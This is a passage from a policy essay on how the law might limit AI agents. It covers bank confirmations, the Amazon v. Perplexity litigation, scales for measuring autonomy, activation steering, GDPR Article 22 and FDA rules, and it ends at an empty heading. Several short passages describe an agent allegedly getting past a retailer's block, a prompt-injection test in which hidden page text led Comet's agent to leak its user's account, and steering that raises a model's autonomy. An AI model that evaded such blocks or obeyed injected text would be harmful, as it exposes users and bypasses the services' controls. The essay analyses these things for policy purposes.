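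The two views also differ on which harm the restriction is meant to prevent. A rule that 95% of companies obeyed would largely keep society from handing most of its work to agents. Someone could still lose control of a very capable agent, because that danger depends on the best agent that anybody runs. The restriction would delay that danger by perhaps three to eight months, the time between the first closed model that would be dangerous as an agent and the first open-weight one. Testers and defenders could use the time, but only a limit on publishing the most capable weights would extend it much further.

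Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. If Congress adopted the chairs' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, researchers could check whether contractors obeyed and whether they also dropped the models from their other business. If many contractors quietly kept using them, that would suggest that legal risk does not deter companies much when a model is cheap and good. A ban on agents would be a harder test of deterrence, because a contractor can replace a Chinese model with an American one that does the same job, while a company barred from using agents would have no such substitute.

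An experiment could measure how much protection comes from releasing a model without agentic training. A developer would train two copies of a large model, one with agentic training and one without, and give an outside team a fixed budget, say $100,000, to turn the second into an agent. If the modified copy came close to the first on tasks that take a person several days, leaving out the training would provide almost no protection. If it stayed far behind, leaving out the training might delay agentic use long enough to matter.

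Incident records would help show how much the number of self-run agents matters. If agents that people run themselves caused serious harm about as often, per agent, as commercial ones do, 135,000 of them would add little to the harm from many millions of commercial agents. But if a handful of deliberately misused agents caused most of the damage, the restriction would fail in its purpose even if very few agents escaped it.

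## Limits set by the services that agents act on

An agent built on a downloaded model has no provider to cut it off, but it still depends on other companies' services for much of what it does. A shop has to accept its order, a bank has to release the money, and a mail service has to deliver its messages. If these services refused every action that a person had not taken or confirmed, the limit would apply whichever model the agent ran on. The invoice program would have stopped at its fourth step if the mail server had required the writer's fingerprint before sending anything.

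### How services try to keep agents out

The cheapest way for a service to restrict agents is by contract. Amazon's Conditions of Use, which shoppers accept when they open an account, require AI agents to identify themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that these terms bind the shopper, not the company that made the agent. Amazon can enforce them by refusing orders or closing accounts, but this punishes its own customers.

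Software also sends a label, called a user-agent string, whenever it requests a web page. A site can list unwelcome labels in a file called robots.txt, and in September 2026 Amazon used its file to tell 99 named programs to stay out entirely. Nothing forces a program to obey the file, and Meta had published no label for its agent Muse, so Amazon had no name to add. Labels were unreliable long before agents existed. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that Chrome's label also contains the names of rival browsers, because websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise.

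Digital signatures make an agent's label hard to forge. The company behind the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Visa announced such a scheme for shopping agents in October 2025. Signatures let a shop admit agents it trusts, but a missing signature doesn't reveal an agent, because requests from people are unsigned too.

A site has to detect undeclared agents from clues such as click speed or network address. Amazon identified Muse's visits but has not explained how. Muse runs on a virtual computer in the cloud, so its requests may have come from recognisable data-centre addresses. An agent on its owner's laptop uses the home connection, and if it also shares the browser's passwords and cookies (the small files that keep a user signed in), to the website "it's basically the user", in Educated Guesswork's words. Puzzles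 meant to stop bots are little help, since researchers at ETH Zurich wrote software in 2024 that solved all the picture puzzles it was given by Google's system. The home-made agents that no provider can cut off are therefore also the hardest for a shop to recognise.

The law can back up a service's controls, as it does for concert tickets. In 2016, the US Congress made it illegal to get around a ticket site's limits on purchases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases more than four years later, against three New York brokers it accused of using automated software to help buy over 150,000 tickets. They paid $3.7 million of a $31 million penalty because they could not afford the rest. A person whose agent buys two tickets would be much harder to find than brokers buying on that scale.

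A service that requires every user to confirm an action doesn't need to detect which users are agents. Since 2019, European Union rules have required banks to check two of three things before most online payments: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Each approval must also cover one amount and one recipient. An agent on a laptop can fill a shopping basket, but if the bank requires a fingerprint on the owner's phone, the owner has to approve the payment.

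This check has gaps. An agent that can read its owner's text messages can read a code that the bank sends by text. Banks may skip the check for payments of up to €30, until the skipped payments number five or add up to €100, depending on which limit the bank applies. Customers can also exempt shops they trust, and a person may approve a payment without reading it. But confirmation takes honest users very little time. If a household's agent makes 20 purchases a week and each takes 15 seconds to approve, approvals take five minutes a week. They give the household control over the last step only, since the agent has already chosen the shop, the product and the price.

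### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is the main legal test of whether a service can keep out an agent that uses a user's login. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

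The two companies had argued about agents before. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had used Amazon accounts it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for customers. Perplexity had then agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. When Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025, it blocked it with a technical barrier. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's label to avoid the block.

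Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close but sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users' permission did not protect a company that kept sending messages through their Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during the appeal.

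On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Smith's opinion concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and in the court's view the Assistant is only a tool that someone uses. The Supreme Court had defined access in 2021 as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, because they exchange screenshots and instructions only with the user's machine. *Power Ventures* did not settle the point because the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

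The court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and judges resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of aiding it. Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract harm, and thought it unclear how much shoppers would blame the Assistant when they had chosen to use it.

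The decision concerns only a temporary order, based on the facts the parties had presented by then, and doesn't establish a right to bring an agent into any website. Smith left open whether an AI company that controlled its agent differently might itself be entering a website, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In practice, website operators in the Ninth Circuit's territory can still block an agent like Comet, but they can't rely on anti-hacking law to make its developer stop.

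On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote on rehearing it. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on November 20, the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By December 1, the judge had cut parts of the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

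Muse could be a test case for the question that Smith left open. On September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorized agent violated its Conditions of Use. Comet runs on the shopper's machine, but Muse runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides, so a computer under Meta's control may be contacting Amazon. Meta could reply that the virtual machine belongs to the user, since Meta describes it as the user's own dedicated computer.

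### The case for letting agents in

Amazon has commercial reasons, unrelated to safety, to keep agents out. Its advertising business, which depends on people seeing sponsored products, brought in more than $68 billion in 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for those adverts. Amazon also has its own agents. Alexa for Shopping launched in May 2026, and Buy for Me shops at other companies' stores.

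Amazon replies that a delivery app needs a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it, and that shopping agents should follow the same rule. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon also has a real security concern, because text hidden in a web page can redirect an agent. Educated Guesswork describes a test by the browser company Brave in which Comet's agent summarised a Reddit page containing such text and, as a result, gave an attacker its user's Perplexity account and email. But any company that makes browsers has security flaws to fix, and Educated Guesswork doubts that this risk alone explains the lawsuit.

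A retailer that blocks rival agents and sells its own controls whose agents may act but does little to keep AI non-agentic, and its shoppers may get an agent that serves the retailer. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft law to prevent this on June 29, 2026. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the AI AGENT Act would cover platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. Each platform would have to maintain an interface that lets customers use an agent of their choice, on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. The agent's provider would first have to register it with the FTC. The agent would have to protect the user's data, keep records of its actions, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. These duties would also apply to the platforms' own agents.

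The competition argument draws on telephone regulation. In 1968, American regulators made the telephone monopoly let customers attach other companies' devices to its network. A 1996 law required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched provider. Goodman credits such rules with creating consumer choice and encouraging innovation in neighbouring markets, eventually including the internet. If shoppers could send any agent to Amazon, a new company could compete by building a better agent without first building a warehouse network.

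Under the draft, a large platform could no longer exclude all outside agents, as a non-agentic restriction would require. But registration would solve part of the identification problem, because platforms would know which agents were visiting and who was responsible for them. If Congress later wanted to limit agents' autonomy, it could make human approval of every purchase a condition of registration. The draft may never become law. Congress did not pass Warner's 2019 bill to open up social media platforms, and Goodman notes that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta.

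Even without such a law, shops would find it hard to keep agents out for long. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* reports that few people buy through agents yet, so the block probably costs Amazon little. Muse already connects directly to Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online stores. If a tenth of shoppers came to rely on agents, a shop that allowed agents could take those customers from shops that blocked them. Retailers would then be in the same position as the AI developers in the repeated game, and an agreement among them to refuse agents could break antitrust law too.

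### Which actions services could control

Payments are the most promising place to apply this control. A few regulated banks and card companies handle most of them, already check identities, and often lose money when a payment is fraudulent. Muse, for example, pays with single-use cards from Link, a service of the payment company Stripe, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Stripe could require the owner's approval for each card, whatever the shop's policy on agents. Meta says Muse already asks its user to confirm sensitive actions, but Meta can relax that rule at any time. A bank's check, by contrast, would apply to every agent that used the account.

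Services that verify identity could do the same. A bank can require a live face scan to open an account, and a land registry can require a verified signature. These checks might also slow down an agent that had escaped its owner's control, because it would need money and accounts to rent computers. However, it might steal both or persuade a person to help. Business payments are harder to control than household ones because companies often pay hundreds of suppliers from one file that an employee approves all at once, and an agent could prepare that file.

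Mail services have less power over agents. Google reviews outside apps before they may read its customers' Gmail, but it exempts software that people write for their own use, such as the invoice program. Google could require a fingerprint for each message sent, but people send far more messages than payments and would soon tire of the prompts. The agent could also draft messages all day for its owner to approve all at once.

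Operating systems can block actions on the computer itself. Windows normally shows prompts for administrator permission on a separate screen that other programs can't click. Microsoft could require these prompts for more actions, such as one program controlling another. But the computer's owner can switch off the prompts or install a free operating system that doesn't have them.

Much agentic work never reaches an outside service. A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers and have agents write software, analyse its records or design a product, without involving a shop or bank until somebody sells the result. AI developers can run research agents the same way. Limits set by services could make an agent ask before it spends its owner's money, but they would not affect autonomous research or most of the growth that agents produce in Sytsma's simulations.

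## Defining and measuring autonomy for a legal limit

A law could reach the agents that never touch a shop or a bank. To enforce it, a court would have to decide whether a particular product was over the line, and the word "agent" is too vague to settle that. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Software that files a tax return unattended by following a fixed sequence of steps might meet the first definition and fail the second. The European Union's AI Act doesn't define the term at all, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

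### The model or the system

A legislature could limit AI models or the systems built from them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 papers and more than 80 official documents and found no consistent boundary between the two. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In the invoice example, the language model is the model, and the language model and program together are the system.

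A limit on models can't set an autonomy level, because an invoice program runs on the same model parameters whether or not it waits for approval. A law could only ban or allow the parameters, and a ban would also remove systems that only give advice. A limit on systems can apply to agents and not to advisers, but there are far more systems than models, and many belong to people who have never dealt with a regulator.

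Courts can distinguish between an AI model and the components developers add to it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, EU law regulates the model and the system separately, with different duties for the model's provider, the system's provider and whoever deploys the system. None of these duties caps autonomy. The strictest ones begin in December 2027 at the earliest. They apply to safety components of regulated products and to eight listed areas of use, such as education and justice, so a shopping agent would probably not be covered. The Commission can cite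 a model's autonomy or tool use as a reason to designate it a "systemic risk", which brings risk-management duties. A cap would need a way to measure autonomy, and researchers have proposed at least three.

### Grading by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. They treat it as separate from ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

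1. **Operator.** The user plans the work, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point.
3. **Consultant.** The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
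5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

The names of the levels can be misleading. A rule that a person must approve every action corresponds to level 1, not level 4, because a level 4 agent seeks approval only for some actions. An outputs-only rule is stricter than all five levels, since even a level 1 agent can carry out a task on request.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a scale that fits a restriction better because it grades what the software has permission to do. At A1, a system can analyse, recommend and propose but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At A2, it can act only after a person approves. At A3, it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4, it can also delegate to other systems. A law requiring non-agentic use would cap systems at A1, and one requiring approval of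 each action would cap them at A2.

Feng and colleagues suggest enforcing their levels through certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool, it would have to renew the certificate. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already applies the levels to agents that companies build for themselves.

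To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If its score reached a chosen threshold, it would be at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user would offer simple approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the score reached the threshold. The least user involvement the agent needed to reach it would determine its level.

This test mixes autonomy with competence, which is a serious flaw for a legal cap. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a shopping agent buys the right item 70% of the time without asking anyone. It would fail the first round and might pass only with a user's advice, which would put it at level 3. A more reliable version would be at level 5, although both spend their owner's money without permission. A company could also lower its product's level by persuading the testers to use harder tasks.

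### Scoring the scaffold's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score a scaffold by reading its code. Nobody has to run the agent, so inspection is cheaper and safer than testing. They give each of five attributes one of three scores:

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
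| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Internet and host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Consulted at every step | Consulted about stopping | Never consulted |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The invoice program would get the middle score for its actions and its log, and the highest for the other three attributes. Adding the line that waits for approval would change only the human-in-the-loop score, from highest to lowest.

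Three researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. They looked for settings such as the one that determines whether the program consults a person always, only about stopping, or never. Eight applications got the highest score for actions, and seven never consulted the user. The researchers' agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 overall and 0.65 on human involvement. It was only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace. The low agreement on actions is a problem for a court, which most needs to know what the software can do.

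The settings can also suggest more human oversight than there is. An AutoGen program set to "always" consult a person may still continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. One agent may consult the user while others work unsupervised in the background. An inspection, like a provider's review before launch, covers only one version of the code.

### Reading the model's activations

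*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency inside the model. It divides agency into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (making reasonable assumptions instead of asking) and goal persistence (trying other approaches after a failure).

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers would record these in situations where the model shows one of the three traits strongly or weakly. They would then train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts the trait's strength. To change the trait, software would adjust a layer's activations while the model runs:

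h ← h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the direction associated with the trait, and α is the size of the push. The software would adjust α until a second probe gave the desired reading between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call this an "agency slider". They argue that such readings would allow a law to require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive industries and forbid systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could also use the readings to set premiums.

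Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and say their approach still needs empirical validation. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) later tried something similar on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. When Yap pushed the model's activations towards autonomy in 50 test scenarios, its requests for the user's help fell from an average of 1.04 per scenario to 0.12, and its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10.

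The other results are less encouraging for a legal cap. Yap tested five traits, and the adjustments mostly changed whether the model asked or acted. None reliably changed persistence. The probe for attitude to risk was as accurate as the one for eagerness to use tools, but pushing along its direction only made the model less active. A probe can therefore predict a trait accurately without being useful for controlling it.

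Even a working slider would be easy to reverse on a downloaded model, since Yap increased autonomy without retraining. A scaffold can also make up for low goal persistence by pasting the goal back into the log and calling the model again.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a law lets AI systems advise but forbids them to cause outside effects that no person has decided on. The three measures would handle four difficult products as follows:

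| Product | Correct result | User's role | Scaffold code | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster whose advice is always followed | Legal | Correct | Correct | Probably correct |
| Agent whose user approves 500 actions an hour | Illegal | Wrong | Wrong | Unreliable |
| Predictor that writes a program, which then acts | Predictor legal, program illegal if it relies on a model to decide | Correct if graded separately | Correct if inspected separately | Unreliable |
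| Coding assistant in a closed sandbox | Legal | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

A warehouse manager who always orders the quantity a model forecasts is still only taking advice, because the manager places the orders and the software has no tools. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, likewise leave responsibility with the business when AI only analyses and presents information, and expect the business to prevent rubber-stamping through training and procedures. None of the three measures would detect the manager's habit. An auditor would need a record of how often the manager departs from the forecast.

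A system is formally at level 1, and gets the lowest autonomy score for human involvement, even if the person approving its actions handles 500 an hour and has about seven seconds for each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that such approval means little. Users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A person approving 500 actions an hour would reach 50 in six minutes.

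Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making an automated check the default in place of manual approval. The testers were also not protecting their own projects. But inserting dangerous requests and counting how many the person stops, as Anthropic did, is a better measure than any of the three. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may preserve more control than asking about every action.

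In the third case, a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to write a program that reorders stock each night, then runs it. If the program orders 20 boxes whenever fewer than five remain, it is ordinary automation following a rule the shopkeeper chose. If it calls a model each night to decide what to buy, it is an agent. The difference would be visible in the program's code but not in the chatbot's activations, which contain information only about the model that wrote the program. The result changes if the chatbot's provider runs the program on its own servers, because the provider then operates the agent. A long program that the shopkeeper has never read is harder to classify, because it may follow rules that nobody chose.

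The sandboxed assistant writes and tests code for hours without asking anyone, but a person decides whether any of it leaves the sandbox. Feng and colleagues would grade it as highly autonomous, though they think even level 5 may be justified in a closed environment. They treat the range of things an agent can affect as a separate property. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) grades that property on a second five-level scale. An activation probe would give the same reading inside the sandbox as outside. Code inspection covers the environment directly, but it has to include the network settings, because AutoGen's standard containers protect the host computer but still allow internet access.

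### Definitions that survive relabelling

A company under an autonomy cap would gain by calling its agent an assistant. Driving automation levels have created a similar incentive for carmakers. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) notes that Level 2, at which the driver must supervise, was the highest level many US states allowed without formal regulation. The cars in five fatal Tesla crashes were also Level 2. A manufacturer can keep a car at Level 2 by instructing drivers to watch the road, whether or not they do. Grading AI agents by the user's role has the same weakness if the company gets to describe the role.

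Regulators can punish a misleading label, but that may leave the product unchanged. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department found that Tesla's marketing terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading. Tesla avoided having its licences suspended by changing the wording, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Unlike Tesla, which overstated its cars' autonomy, a company under a cap would understate how autonomous its product is.

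*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 on general-purpose systems. Under the draft, a provider can't escape the high-risk rules with a disclaimer if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. However, a disclaimer can still shift work to customers. A customer who turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must help with documents and testing unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system that way.

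The most enforceable definition would depend on whether the software has any tool, password or connection that lets it cause an outside effect without a person's separate approval. Whatever the company calls the product, inspectors could check this in the code, and banks and mail services could confirm which software has access to an account. The definition should apply to the most autonomous setting a product offers, because users change the defaults. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had either bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The definition should also cover whoever assembles and runs the system, not only the model's developer.

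Certificates based on the user's role could supplement this rule if outside testers observed what users do. A limit on activations is not yet enforceable, because nobody has shown that a low reading prevents a complete system from acting. If the law allows action after approval, it would need a minimum standard for that approval. A regulator might require reviewers to stop at least half of the dangerous actions that inspectors insert. The testers in Anthropic's study would not have met that standard, since they stopped only 13.6%.

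## Laws that already favour advice over action

Some laws are already more lenient toward software that advises than toward software that acts. European data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement, American medical law exempts programs that only advise a doctor, and California regulates where a car may drive itself. The EU has also proposed rules for shopping agents. None of these laws covers AI in general, but they offer some evidence of whether a legal limit on AI agents would last once companies had a reason to get around it.

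### Automated decisions under the GDPR

France restricted fully automated decisions about people in 1978, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied a similar rule since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

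Because of the word "solely", companies can try to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the software proposes. When drivers sued Uber over losing accounts that its software had flagged for fraud, Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Uber then failed to explain the decisions as ordered, and a lower court made it pay €584,000.

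Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some software that only gives advice. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, computes scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because the lender had made the decision. The court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have no protection, since the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

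SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not normally decisive on its own. That may be true, but a lender can say so without changing how it decides, and an applicant can't observe the decision. This makes Article 22 difficult to enforce. The article had applied for almost five years before the Uber judgment, and both cases began with individuals who were willing to sue.

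In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule by rewording Article 22 so that companies could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own. The existing article is still in force.

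Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the general ban with a general permission. A British lender can now let software refuse a loan without relying on one of the old exceptions. The lender must tell the applicant, who can contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also sets a demanding test for human review, since it counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, though it no longer requires such review in most cases.

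Article 22 would not restrict most AI agents, because it covers only significant decisions about individuals. An agent that buys its owner's groceries, writes software or sends a publisher an invoice falls outside it. The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling is more useful than the article because, applied to a general restriction on agents, it would cover a warehouse manager who always orders what a model forecasts. A rule based on the software's tools would miss that case. But the same reasoning would make a model's provider responsible for how customers use its answers, which the provider often cannot see. SCHUFA sells lenders one kind of score for a known purpose, while a chatbot's provider may have a billion users with many different purposes.

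### Medical software that a doctor can check

American medical law makes advice cheaper to sell. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease usually counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before anyone can sell it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
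2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes close to a legal definition of real advice. It depends on time as well as information, because people rely on software more when they are in a hurry. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation to industry, describes a program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from blood pressure, smoking and test results. The FDA does not intend to regulate the program if it predicts long-term risk, but treats it as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the doctor may have to act before checking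 the reasoning. Under the same approach, a person who approves 500 of an agent's actions an hour would not count as reviewing them.

Developers have a reason to design products that fit the exemption, even when the design doesn't help doctors. In 2022, the FDA interpreted "recommendations" to mean a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that this seemed to require several options even when only one was clinically appropriate. A developer could stay exempt by adding treatments that a doctor ought to reject, which would not improve the doctor's review.

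The FDA has moved the boundary in both directions, although the four conditions have not changed since Congress wrote them. A 2019 draft would have spared some low-risk software even if the doctor could not evaluate the basis for its advice. The final guidance of 2022 dropped that general leniency, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) suggested that concerns about the accuracy of tools built into hospital record systems might explain the change. In January 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A later FDA could reverse this without new legislation, because the agency still interprets the statute as it did before.

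Enforcement is light by design. A developer decides for itself whether its software qualifies and doesn't have to notify the FDA, so the agency may learn of a mistake only after a complaint or an inspection. Developers still have good reason to be careful, because selling an unapproved device is illegal and hospitals don't want to buy one.

The exemption is hard to copy for general-purpose AI for two reasons. First, a language model may not be able to show the real basis for its advice. Reed and colleagues point out that a model asked for its reasoning will produce a plausible account that need not be true. A doctor can still check the advice against a guideline or a clinical trial, and the FDA wants recommendations to rest on well-understood sources like these. Second, many questions that people ask a general adviser have no such source. Covington also notes that the new guidance doesn't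 address AI directly, including chatbots for doctors.

The other difficulty is that the exemption is valuable only because the normal rules are strict. A company needs no approval to sell a shopping agent, so it would gain nothing from an exemption for shopping advisers. Legislators would first have to impose a burden on agents, such as a licence or heavier liability, and then exempt products that only advise. General-purpose models can also go beyond exempt advice and produce regulated output. Gary Weissman and colleagues tested two popular language models in 2025 and found that both readily gave the kind of medical output that the FDA would treat as coming from a device.

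### Whether the person really reviews

Article 22 and the FDA's exemption both depend on a person exercising judgement. The FDA offers little evidence for its concern about over-reliance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the guidance for citing only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute, but newer medical evidence supports the concern.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

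| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so radiologists might take more care in a real clinic, though they might also be busier there.

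Evidence from ordinary administration supports this. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to clerks having little time and worrying about having to justify changes to their superiors, rather than to the program's accuracy. Users of Anthropic's programming agent showed much the same habit, so the problem isn't confined to overworked public offices.

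People don't always defer to software, though. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The economist Megan Stevenson found that the change increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. But judges have their own authority and professional views, and they aren't penalized for disagreeing with a program. A clerk or a tired shopper is in a weaker position to disagree, and most people approving an agent's actions will probably be more like the clerk.

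In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies called for, and proposed that agencies should have to prove their oversight works before adopting an algorithm. None of the laws described here requires that proof. The Dutch judges in the Uber case examined the quality of the review, but only after the drivers had lost their income.

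### Driverless cars in California

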